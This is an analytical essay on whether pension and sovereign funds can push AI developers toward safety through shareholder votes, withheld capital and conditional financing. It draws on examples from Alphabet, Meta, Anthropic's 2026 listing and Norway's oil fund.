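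Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said that if the country had not suspended its oil fund's ethics rules, the fund might have had to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). He also argued that AI and data analysis were blurring the distinction between military and civilian technology, IPE reported. The government denied acting out of fear of the United States, where the fund has more than half its assets.

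Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, disputed the main reason. In Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), she said that the decision "had no root in reality" because the fund had not been about to sell those shares. Her account is hardly more encouraging for a compact than Stoltenberg's, which implies that the fund could not afford to apply its own rules to its largest holdings. In her account, parliament suspended the rules for every company because it feared that the fund would have to apply them to those holdings.

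The guidelines exist to keep the fund out of serious wrongdoing, and selling Microsoft would not have protected the rest of the portfolio. The pause therefore doesn't show that Norway would ignore a danger to all its investments. But it does make a threat to withhold capital from large technology companies less credible, and Friedman's compact ends with that threat.

The fund has made no ethical divestments since the vote. On 15 October 2026 the commission recommended letting it invest in some companies that help make nuclear weapons, if they are based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. extraETF's *Tabu-Bruch beim Norwegischen Staatsfonds* (2026) reports that the commission also wants the council to supply analysis instead of recommendations and to stop publishing its reports automatically, which would deprive other investors of a useful source.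 Consultation runs until 15 January, and the government will make its own proposals in spring 2027. HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* reports that the government should have a majority in parliament if it adopts the commission's proposals. Meanwhile, the fund keeps its technology shares and their voting rights.

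## What shareholder votes can change at AI companies

On 5 June 2026, Norway's fund opposed the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, by voting for a proposal that called for a report on how governments use Google's cloud and AI services. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results, puts support at 6.01%. Google's two founders hold more than half of the votes, so nothing they oppose can pass. But the proposal also lost badly among the other shareholders, which suggests founders are not the only obstacle to governing AI companies by vote.

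### How a shareholder proposal works

Suppose the nurse's pension fund wants an American AI company to publish its safety test results. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, the fund can put this request to a shareholder vote at the annual meeting. The fund must have held shares in the company for a set period, but as little as $2,000 worth can be enough, according to the National Law Review. The company must then print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting. The board's reasons for opposing the proposal usually appear next to it. Most shareholders vote by returning a proxy card that tells the company how to cast their votes.

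A company can leave a proposal out on any of 13 grounds, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains. One is that the proposal deals with the company's ordinary business, which the law leaves to its managers. Another is that state law does not let shareholders decide the matter. Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC* notes that this usually applies to proposals written as requirements instead of recommendations. State law gives the board the power to run the company, so the fund has to request the test results, and the board may refuse even if 90% of shareholders vote for it.

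Boards have a reason to heed advisory votes, because the same shareholders elect the directors. At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign. An advisory vote is therefore a warning, because shareholders who get no response can vote against the directors at the next election. The board can safely ignore that warning if the company's founders hold most of the votes.

### Who controls the votes

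Unequal voting shares, which give founders or a trust more votes than their economic stake would carry, are common among the leading AI companies.

| Company | Who has control | How |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page (27.4% of votes) and Sergey Brin (25.3%) | Shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (about 60% of votes) | Shares with ten votes each |
| Microsoft | Nobody | One vote per share |
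| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk (a majority of votes) | Shares with extra votes |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The right to appoint the directors |
| Anthropic | The seven founders (at least 50.1% of general votes) and a trust | One special share each for the founders' company and the trust |

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and make up 6.9% of all shares but 58.9% of the votes. Class A shares, which investors can buy on the exchange, carry one vote each and 41.1% of the total. Class C shares make up 45% of the company and carry no votes. Even if every pension fund, sovereign fund and asset manager in the world voted its Class A shares for a safety proposal, the Class B holders could still defeat it. Alphabet also pays its staff in Class C shares, so issuing more stock to them doesn't weaken the founders' control.

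Zuckerberg's position at Meta is much the same. No proposal he opposed could have passed at the company's annual meeting in May 2026, and none will pass while he keeps his shares.

Microsoft is the only company in the table where outside investors could outvote management. It builds some of its own AI models, but it has mattered more to the field as an investor in OpenAI and a supplier of computing power. Microsoft's shareholders could ask it to attach safety conditions to the computing power it supplies, but they cannot choose OpenAI's directors.

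### How Alphabet's other shareholders voted

Alphabet doesn't publish its voting results by class of share, but anyone can estimate how shareholders other than Class B holders voted by assuming that all Class B holders voted with the board and subtracting their Class B votes. For instance, the proposal on the data used to train AI received 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes, or 12.2%. Subtracting the 8.36 billion Class B votes leaves about 4.01 billion, of which the proposal received 37.6%.

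| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | All votes | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on misinformation generated by AI | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on data privacy and government use (backed by Norway) | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Oversight of AI written into the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
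| Report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 4.6% |

These figures are upper limits. If some Class B holders did not vote or voted for a proposal, support among other shareholders was lower than the table shows.

Support barely changed between the two years. In 2025, the training data proposal had received 12.3% of all votes and the equal voting proposal 30.6%. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page in an investor network's resolution database, gives the sponsors' estimate that 98% of unaffiliated votes backed equal voting that year.

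Outside shareholders therefore almost all want more power, but most of them rejected every proposal about AI. If Alphabet had given each share one vote, all five would still have failed. The outsiders would even have re-elected the board's chair, John Hennessy, with an estimated 53.8%. A compact of asset owners would have to win over other investors, including the big asset managers, before founders' control affected the result.

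The size of an investor coalition can also be misleading, because a fund votes only the shares it owns in the company concerned. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that more than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion supported the proposal that Norway's fund backed. Together they held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of a company worth roughly $4.4 trillion.

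Those investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, wanted Alphabet to say whether it could see what governments did with its technology and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. They also worried that Alphabet had weakened its safeguards in 2025, when it removed from its AI principles a pledge to avoid weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. One member of the coalition argued that the company would lose talented recruits. Alphabet's board replied that it already had a privacy framework and made extensive disclosures.

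Investors told Nolan before the meeting that they did not expect to win and hoped the pressure would lead to a proper review. This is a reasonable use of a losing vote, but there is little evidence that it works at Alphabet. According to the analysis of the meeting, only one proposal influenced the company. The United Church of Canada's pension plan had asked for AI oversight in the audit committee's charter, and the board answered that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The new committee met once that year, and the order of events does not show that the proposal led the board to create it.

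### What the proposals ask for

None of the five AI proposals at Alphabet was mainly about catastrophic risk. Two concerned data, and the others concerned misinformation, water and the duties of a board committee. The committee proposal comes closest, since a committee in charge of AI could ask whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Only the water proposal received less support.

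New filings for the 2027 meetings have even less to do with existential risk. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the labour-linked investor group's proposals asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose how much revenue their AI products generate and how much they would need to earn a competitive return on what they have spent. The group acknowledges on the same page that even the leading developers see significant and "perhaps existential" risks in the pace of AI. Of the nine proposals, four are about spending, five are about oversight, rights or other disclosures, and none is chiefly about preventing a catastrophe.

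SOC may have chosen a question that more investors want answered. Its 2026 proposal at Alphabet, about the effects of US immigration policy, received 1.8% of the vote. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion, and a trustee can ask what that money will earn without having a view on extinction. The answers might slow AI development if they convinced investors that companies were overspending, but they might equally encourage more spending. Amazon will be the most informative test because, unlike Alphabet and Meta, it has no controlling shareholder.

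The low votes at Alphabet are weak evidence of how asset owners would vote on catastrophic risk, because nobody has asked them to vote on it. A fund could propose that the board commission an independent safety audit before each major release and publish a summary. This would be an advisory version of what Friedman wants. The company might try to exclude the proposal as ordinary business, and the fund would have to argue that a decision that could endanger the public is not ordinary business.

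### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's prospectus sets out an unusual voting structure. The company's seven founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. According to the Financial Express account of the revised prospectus, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. Public investors get Class A shares with one vote each, and all Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%.

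The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, holds a second special share. This share also brings no profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Partner companies hold shares without ordinary votes, and employees other than the founders will get shares with votes on only a few matters.

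Public shareholders can vote on the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals, but the founders' votes decide both, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Public shareholders can therefore win only when the founders agree with them. They can also sell their shares. They might be able to sue if the directors neglected Anthropic's public mission, because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a wider good. Such a case would be hard to win, since directors have a lot of freedom in how they strike that balance.

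The founders' control ends once most of them have gone and their special share no longer exists, though the report does not give the exact trigger. The board will then become a classified board, with about a third of the directors up for election each year, so shareholders would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of it. Large investors usually oppose this structure. The trust's power does not depend on the founders' share. If the trust's share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions under the prospectus.

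Anthropic presents this structure as protection. Its filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the structure lets them turn down investors who want a faster release. The worked example of the untested model supports this reading. People who owned only the developer gained from taking any risk below about 17%, so a board that obeyed them would be reckless from the rest of the world's point of view, and someone has to be able to refuse them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public duties, as one would expect if those duties had any force.

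On the opposite reading, the founders and trustees have freed themselves from anyone who could correct them. SOC Investment Group accuses technology executives of using super-voting shares and compliant boards to escape accountability to the investors whose money they want. It urged pension funds to be cautious about Anthropic's listing and asked three of the banks handling it to postpone the sale. Each founder has between 241 and 246 million Class A shares, counting some options and similar rights, so much of their wealth presumably depends on this one company. This gives them a financial incentive to take risks with everyone else's assets, which their concern about safety would have to outweigh.

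The trust is the better safeguard in this respect because its share pays nothing. It can also replace most of the board if the founders become reckless. But public shareholders don't choose the trustees, and they have no remedy if the trustees prove timid or mistaken.

Only about a ninth of the outside votes at Alphabet supported a modest proposal on board oversight of AI, which suggests that giving public shareholders more power would not make Anthropic safer, at least for now. A universal owner might still want some protection in case the trust fails, such as a right to see independent safety audits or to vote on any change to the trust's powers. It would have had the most influence over such terms while negotiating to buy shares privately, before Anthropic listed.

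### The SEC's plan to abolish the proposal rule

American shareholders may soon lose the procedure for putting these questions on the ballot. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942. If the rule is repealed, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether the company has to include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials.

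The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that Rule 14a-8 exceeds the commission's legal authority, has held back the development of state law, and forces the commission to make judgements about that law. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) reports another argument, that shareholders use proposals to advance interests most other investors don't share, since few proposals win a majority. The AI votes at Alphabet fit that description. However, a proposal can be useful before a majority supports it, because the vote shows the board and other investors how many shareholders are worried.

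The SEC had already withdrawn from most disputes over the rule. Its staff used to tell companies whether they could safely leave a proposal out. They stopped giving such opinions in November 2025, with one exception, which they ended in August 2026. Companies now decide for themselves, and shareholders who disagree have to go to court. Six did so in the 2026 season, after half a century with hardly any such cases. New York pension funds sued AT&T for leaving out a proposal on workforce diversity data, and AT&T quickly agreed to include it.

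Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than the year before. Proposals on social issues fell from 209 to 141 and those on the environment from 110 to 75, while those on corporate governance rose by about 21%. A&O Shearman thinks shareholders may have judged that companies were too likely to exclude social and environmental proposals. If so, a proposal about board oversight of AI would have a better chance of reaching a vote than one about AI's effects on society.

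Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a matter at the meeting but would generally have to prepare and send out its own voting materials, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. A second change would weaken this option by letting a company leave the proposal off its own proxy card and then vote on it with the proxies that shareholders had returned, after disclosing how it intended to vote. Shareholders who objected would have to tick a box, which many small shareholders, unlike professional investors, would presumably miss.

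The largest asset owners could afford to send out their own materials, but they have mostly relied on others to file proposals. At Alphabet, faith-based, labour-linked and values-based investors filed six of the ten proposals, and conservative groups filed the other four. Norway's fund voted for a proposal that Zevin filed. If the smaller filers drop out because of the cost, large funds will have to write their own proposals or settle for private meetings and votes against directors.

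The SEC is likely to repeal Rule 14a-8. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects approval, perhaps with adjustments, because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners. The firm also expects lawsuits. The public comment period ended on 20 November. Opponents then turned to Congress, and McRitchie published talking points for them in *Lobby Day* (2026) on 1 December. The spring 2027 shareholder meetings will probably take place under the existing rule.

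### Taking the money to another manager

Many asset owners don't cast their own votes, so they first have to get their managers to vote as they wish. If the contract specifies how the manager must vote, the owner can check the voting record after each season of shareholder meetings and demand an explanation for any votes that didn't comply. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the owner can take back the right to vote or move its money to another manager.

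In 2025, The People's Pension, a British workplace scheme, moved about £28 billion from State Street to Amundi and Invesco. The same year, PFZW, the Dutch fund for nurses and other care workers, ended a mandate of about €14 billion with BlackRock. Both wanted managers that gave more weight to sustainability. The big American firms had by then become much less willing to support climate proposals.

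Losing a client costs a manager more than it could hope to earn from good stewardship. In Kahan and Rock's example, BlackRock would earn only an extra $3.4 million a year in fees by forcing two oil companies to cut their emissions. At the same assumed fee of 0.1%, losing €14 billion in client assets costs it €14 million a year. If a few large owners made their mandates depend on votes about AI safety, managers would therefore have a much stronger reason to care about those votes than the extra fees from stewardship give them.

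Changing managers has a tiny direct effect on any one company. If 3% of the British scheme's £28 billion were in Alphabet, the new manager might vote about £840 million of shares differently, or roughly one four-thousandth of the company. The threat to leave matters more because a manager usually votes all its clients' shares by the same policy, so one large client can influence the votes of far more shares than it owns. Clients who want the opposite policy can make the same threat. The disputes of 2025 were about climate and sustainability in general, which owners had been discussing with managers for years, whereas few owners have yet told their managers what they want on AI.

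### Bostrom's case for letting everyone invest

Wide ownership of an AI company could also serve a purpose largely unrelated to votes on safety. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security, and that people and governments everywhere be free to buy their shares. A foreign government might own up to 20% of such a company. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell.

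Bostrom, a philosopher, hopes this would make rival states less hostile. A government that owns part of the leading developer shares in its profits and has some say in running it, so that government may be less inclined to race against the developer. Powerful people already have an interest in upholding property law, so he also trusts it more than a new institution for AGI. His plan relies on investors putting money in, unlike Friedman's, in which they threaten to withhold it.

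He argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's people, shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

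Bostrom leaves safety mostly to governments, so his plan does not fill the gap that Friedman worries about. It could even widen that gap if a host government became reluctant to impose costly rules on a company whose shareholders included its allies and many of its own voters. His plan also permits unequal voting shares. In one illustration, anyone may buy shares with one vote, citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may buy shares with ten, and founders and other key parties receive shares with a thousand. The ten-vote shares are a clever incentive for governments to sign up to common rules. The thousand-vote shares would leave foreign investors about as powerless as Alphabet's are now, so they would have a reason to want the company to succeed but no way to make it careful.

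## What withholding capital can change

Investors with little voting power can still withhold capital. The effect depends on whether the money would have gone to the company and whether the company can raise the same amount elsewhere.

### Selling shares and refusing new ones

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A pension fund that bought shares in the offering paid $83 each, and nearly all of that went to Anthropic. A fund that bought shares on the exchange that afternoon paid another investor. If either fund sells next year, Anthropic won't have to return any money.

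Selling shares can still affect a company indirectly. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2023) describes two ways. The new owners might press the company harder than the old ones did, which is unlikely if the old owners sold because they cared more than the buyers do. Or the sale might lower the share price and so raise the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors. At a lower share price, the company has to give up a larger stake for every dollar it later raises by issuing shares.

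Refusing to buy new shares, make a loan or join a private round affects a company more directly, because the money would have gone to it. But Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that even this changes much when a project is profitable, since plenty of other investors will fund it. They would rather investors fund useful projects that lose money, which nobody else will finance. In AI that might mean paying for independent testing, which is closer to Harris and Deb's plan for an interim institution than to Friedman's compact.

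### How much the cost of capital rises

Suppose investors who own a fraction *s* of all the wealth in the stock market refuse to hold a certain group of companies. The remaining investors have to hold more of those companies than they would otherwise choose, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. Berk and van Binsbergen show that the group's cost of capital rises, relative to other companies', by approximately

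*m* × *V* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − ρ²)

Here *m* is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets. *V* is the group's fraction of the stock market's total value, and ρ is the correlation between the group's returns and those of all other shares. The correlation matters because investors treat shares that move together as substitutes. At a correlation of 1, they would swap one group for the other without any extra incentive.

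Berk and van Binsbergen set *m* at 6% a year. They counted American companies left out of a well-known ethical index as targeted, which gave a *V* of 27% and a ρ of 0.93. For *s*, they used the share of mutual fund money held by ethical funds, about 2%. With these values, the return a targeted company must offer investors rises by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), for example from 8% to 8.0044%. Raising *s* to 33%, the highest estimate they found from the ethical investment industry, gives a rise of 10.6 basis points. They conclude that a significant effect would require more than 80% of investors to take part.

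The study also examined how share prices changed when companies entered or left the ethical index. The estimated effect of joining was a price increase of about 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

An older model gives a much lower threshold. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, assume that a polluting company cleans up once its higher cost of capital outweighs the cost of cleaning up. With realistic inputs, they find that more than 20% of investors must shun polluters before any polluter reforms. That is the threshold for the first company to change, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen look at when the effect becomes large. In both cases, the number of investors needed depends on how expensive the demanded change is.

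If Friedman's compact asked only for audits, complying would cost much less than rebuilding a polluting factory. But the compact would also have far fewer members than either threshold requires. If all of the 100 largest asset owners joined and held 48% of their $29.3 trillion in assets as shares, they would own about 11% of the world's listed equity. All the world's pension and sovereign funds together would own about 30%.

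The table applies the formula to one AI developer worth $1 trillion that refuses the compact's terms. It assumes the developer makes up 1% of the stock market and its returns have a correlation of 0.7 with those of other shares and are twice as volatile as the market's. The higher volatility multiplies the result by four, because the full version of the formula includes the square of the ratio between the two volatilities. The last column assumes a share priced at 25 times its dividend, so each extra basis point lowers the price by about 0.25%.

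| Who refuses to hold the shares | Share of investors (*s*) | Rise in cost of capital | Fall in the developer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the 100 largest asset owners | 5.5% | 0.7 basis points | $1.8 billion |
| All of the 100 largest asset owners | 11% | 1.5 basis points | $3.8 billion |
| Every pension and sovereign fund | 30% | 5.2 basis points | $13 billion |
| Berk and van Binsbergen's threshold | 80% | 49 basis points | $109 billion |

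These rough estimates suggest what a compact could achieve. Executives who care about their share price would have reason to accept an audit that costs $50 million a year to avoid losing $3.8 billion of market value. That motive would not be enough to make them give up the untested release in the earlier example, which added $200 billion to the developer's value, even if 80% of investors refused to hold the shares. In practice, they might not notice the smaller losses. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading and fell 8.5% on their second, and nobody could have picked out a 0.4% change among those swings.

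### Selling compared with voting

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2021), in *Exit vs. Voice*, compare selling shares with voting them in a single model. Each company can pay to stop polluting, and some investors care about the people it harms. If most investors care even slightly, a binding vote produces the best outcome for society. Selling generally doesn't, because less scrupulous investors buy the cheap shares and undo much of the effect. Unless every investor shuns polluters, the proportion of companies that clean up is smaller than the proportion of investors who shun them. Reforming only some AI developers would be nearly useless if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

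Their main example is DuPont, which in 1984 was releasing a toxic chemical called PFOA into the Ohio River. Filters would have cost $350 million and prevented $1.1 billion of harm, but DuPont did not install them. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of the company, so filters would have cost the family $70 million. A saver with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost about $3.50. If most such savers put even a small value on other people's welfare, a vote among them would have easily approved the filters.

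Like the Bronfmans, the founders of AI companies have much of their wealth in one company, and at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic they also have enough votes to control decisions. Other investors therefore lose the main advantage of keeping their shares, which is the ability to change the company by voting. Broccardo and colleagues find that selling is more effective than voting when most investors are selfish, because voting then achieves nothing. A founder with a majority of votes creates much the same situation, so withholding capital from such a company is a second-best option.

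Some evidence suggests that shareholders can influence companies without a vote. *Influence without Activism* reports that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares. The funds did not file more proposals or vote against more directors, so managers may have been adjusting to what their shareholders wanted. This is a reason for a careful fund to keep its shares, though it may not apply to companies whose founders have made sure they never need shareholders' approval.

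### When a company urgently needs cash

In Broccardo and colleagues' model, companies raise no new money after investors start to worry about pollution. Frontier developers, however, raise new money constantly, and there are several reasons to expect withholding it to have a larger effect than the formula implies.

The formula assumes that other investors can easily buy whatever the members refuse. That is reasonable for a few million shares in an oil company, but less so for a private funding round of tens of billions of dollars. Few investors can provide $5 billion at short notice, and a developer can't replace one of them with many small savers. An AI developer also can't wait long for a better offer if it has already promised to pay for computing power, or if a competitor will release a better model in the meantime. When a respected fund withdraws, other investors may also suspect that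 it has information they lack.

Lenders have the clearest way to attach conditions. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) points out that a lender owns no shares but negotiates triggers, reporting duties and veto rights. A pension fund that lends money for a data centre could require the developer to pass an independent safety audit before it draws each instalment. Developers already accept conditional money. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic's use of AMD chips reached set milestones. A safety milestone would be harder to define but would work in the same way.

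Withholding capital could also make a developer less careful. A company short of money has to cut something, and safety testing is easier to cut than the computing power that earns its revenue. Members of a compact would need to check that a developer they had refused to fund was not cutting its safety testing to save money.

### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, raising $81.3 billion, Mint reports. Its banks then sold another $12.2 billion of shares, and seven technology companies bought $26 billion in a private sale. The total of about $119.5 billion made the offering the largest stock market debut on record. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold stock. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

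Investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic was selling. According to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, institutions ordered more than $500 billion of shares and individuals another $115 billion to $120 billion. Individuals' orders alone exceeded the $93.5 billion public offering. More than half of the nearly 1,200 firms that bid got no shares. Sovereign wealth funds, which Friedman hopes to recruit, were among the bidders that did get shares.

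IPO orders overstate demand because they are not binding and investors who expect to receive only a fraction ask for more than they want. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, calls the orders padded. If only a third of the $615 billion was genuine, investors with 54% of that third would still have had to stay away before Anthropic failed to sell every share at $83. If all of it was genuine, the figure would have been 85%. Even if that many investors had stayed away, Anthropic could have lowered the price or sold fewer shares.

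SOC Investment Group called for a delay on safety grounds in September and published its letter urging caution on 10 November. Two days later, orders for shares in Anthropic's IPO were about six times the number on offer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). The letter may have persuaded some pension funds to stay out, but not enough to affect the sale.

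No asset owner appears to have publicly made its order conditional on safety terms. An order in a public offering states only an amount and perhaps a maximum price, and every buyer gets the same ordinary shares, so a fund that wanted safety terms had to ask for them earlier. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, had a good opportunity to ask in May 2026, when it co-led a $65 billion private round. GIC (2026) describes its approach to investing as long-term and disciplined, like that of the investors Friedman has in mind. Any conditions it negotiated are not public.

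Investors set no conditions even though they had been warned of the danger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* reports that Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages of its prospectus to risks and warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the company was in a position to dictate terms. According to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), it got its banks to accept no fee on the extra shares and asked some bankers not to work with its competitors for six months. A single pension fund that asked for a safety audit would probably have lost its place to another buyer.

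Plentiful capital weakens existing conditions on funding as well as new ones. The listing reduced the conditions on money already committed to Anthropic. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. By buying about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, it turned half of that commitment into cash that Anthropic could spend at once. AMD did the same with $2.5 billion.

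Anthropic also didn't need the money immediately. At the end of September it had $132 billion in cash and investments, and $70.7 billion of commitments due within the following twelve months. Its total commitments are about $900 billion, nearly all for computing power, and some run to 2045. The cash, investments and new money cover little more than a quarter of that total. The rest must come from customers or investors, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. So it might still need money from the members of a compact formed in 2027, though they would have missed the chance to act together in the largest sale.

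### Developers that pay from their own profits

A compact would have very different effects on different developers, because some can pay for AI from other businesses.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Where investors could set conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers, share sales, suppliers' financing | Future share sales and loans |
| OpenAI | Customers, private rounds | Its expected listing in 2027 |
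| xAI | SpaceX, its parent company | SpaceX's future share sales and loans |
| Meta | Advertising profits, debt | Bonds |
| Alphabet | Advertising and cloud profits, debt | Bonds |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI was completing a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 and that xAI had merged with SpaceX, a rocket company, in February. SpaceX then raised $86.2 billion in its stock market listing in June, so anyone who wanted to set conditions on xAI's models would have had to put them to SpaceX.

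Meta had revenue of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and did not need to sell shares to pay for AI. Its position has weakened because its capital spending that quarter exceeded the cash from its operations. The large technology companies now rely on debt for AI, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO draws multiple times the available orders*. Pension funds are natural buyers of such bonds and could in principle ask for terms. But a company with Meta's revenue can easily find other lenders, and it can postpone spending if they charge too much. Anthropic has less freedom to postpone because it has already signed contracts for most of its spending.

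A compact would therefore put the most pressure on independent developers and little on Google and Meta, regardless of which companies are more careful. It might even help the large companies, because an independent developer that can't raise money from pension funds may turn to Google, which already owns 13.4% of Anthropic.

### Money outside the compact

If large asset owners withhold capital, chip and cloud suppliers are the most obvious alternative source. The seven companies in Anthropic's private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. Nvidia planned to buy about $10 billion of shares. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, so some of their investment will return to them as orders. A supplier can therefore profit from an investment that would look poor to a pension fund, and it loses sales if the developer slows down. The suppliers'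 contracts also give them rights that their non-voting shares do not.

Venture funds are a smaller source of money for the largest developers but an important one for new companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* explains that the firm running a venture fund usually puts in less than 5% of the money, while pension funds and similar investors supply most of it. The Centre's research found 182 pension funds that had invested in companies developing AI with current or possible military uses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Pension fund members may well own a small share of a developer that their trustees have never discussed.

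The Centre wants pension funds to write conditions into their contracts with venture firms, which already negotiate fees and lists of excluded investments with their clients. Its conditions concern human rights and military data, but the same contracts could require safety audits. The best venture firms, however, can choose their clients. The Centre argues that losing access to one venture fund is less serious than a scandal affecting the whole pension fund, and that norms will shift if several clients ask at once. The second claim holds if clients coordinate, which is also the problem that Friedman's compact faces.

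Gulf sovereign funds are large enough to replace several pension funds in a private funding round. Their governments want their own AI industries, so they have a reason to invest beyond financial returns and might welcome buying what others refuse. A compact could invite them to join, but it would have to offer something they value more than early access to the technology. Founders can also finance AI themselves if they control a profitable company, as Zuckerberg does, or can sell some of their own shares.

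Western asset owners have the least influence over Chinese developers. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and a developer that lost private backing could turn to the Chinese state. In Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Selby, a managing partner at Peter Thiel's family office, estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind Anthropic's and says he would bet heavily on Chinese AI if he could. His remark shows that some Western investors would finance those competitors if something other than a safety compact weren't preventing them. The border between the United States and China therefore limits capital too, although Friedman wants asset owners to act because governments can't agree across borders.

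Armed forces can pay developers as customers, without buying shares. OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US military in June 2025. The world spends $2.7 trillion a year on its militaries, more than twenty times what Anthropic raised in its record listing, so a government that considered a model vital to its security could easily replace whatever investors withheld.

### How money could move to less careful developers

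Conditions that only some developers accept can increase the danger. If an audit delays a careful developer's model, customers can go to a competitor that refused the audit, and their payments will finance the competitor's next model. Investors outside the compact may also prefer the competitor because it will reach the market first.

A made-up example shows how a small shift of work to developers who refuse audits could cancel the benefit of auditing the others. Suppose developers willing to accept audits do 80% of the work on the most advanced models, and the rest do 20%. The chance of a catastrophe would be 1% a year if the first group did all the work and 3% if the second group did. Weighted by their shares, the risk is 1.4%. Audits then cut the first group's rate to 0.6%, which lowers the overall risk to about 1.1%. But if the investors' conditions also shift more than about 13 percentage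 points of the work to the second group, the overall risk rises above 1.4%.

The shift would probably be small if the audits were quick and cheap, because few customers or investors would change developers to avoid a week's delay. It would be larger if members demanded six-month delays. A compact with limited membership should therefore begin with modest conditions and add stricter ones only as it closes off other sources of money. That may disappoint people who think only strict conditions would prevent a catastrophe.

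No realistic number of pension funds could cut off those sources on their own. In Anthropic's listing, investors with more than half of the genuine demand would have had to refuse, even on the cautious assumption about padded orders. A compact would need help from banks, bond investors and, above all, the companies that supply computing power. A developer can replace a pension fund's money more easily than it can replace Nvidia's chips. Asset owners have some influence over suppliers through their votes at Microsoft. But suppliers that sold computing power only to audited developers would lose sales, and some of them compete with the developers they would be judging.

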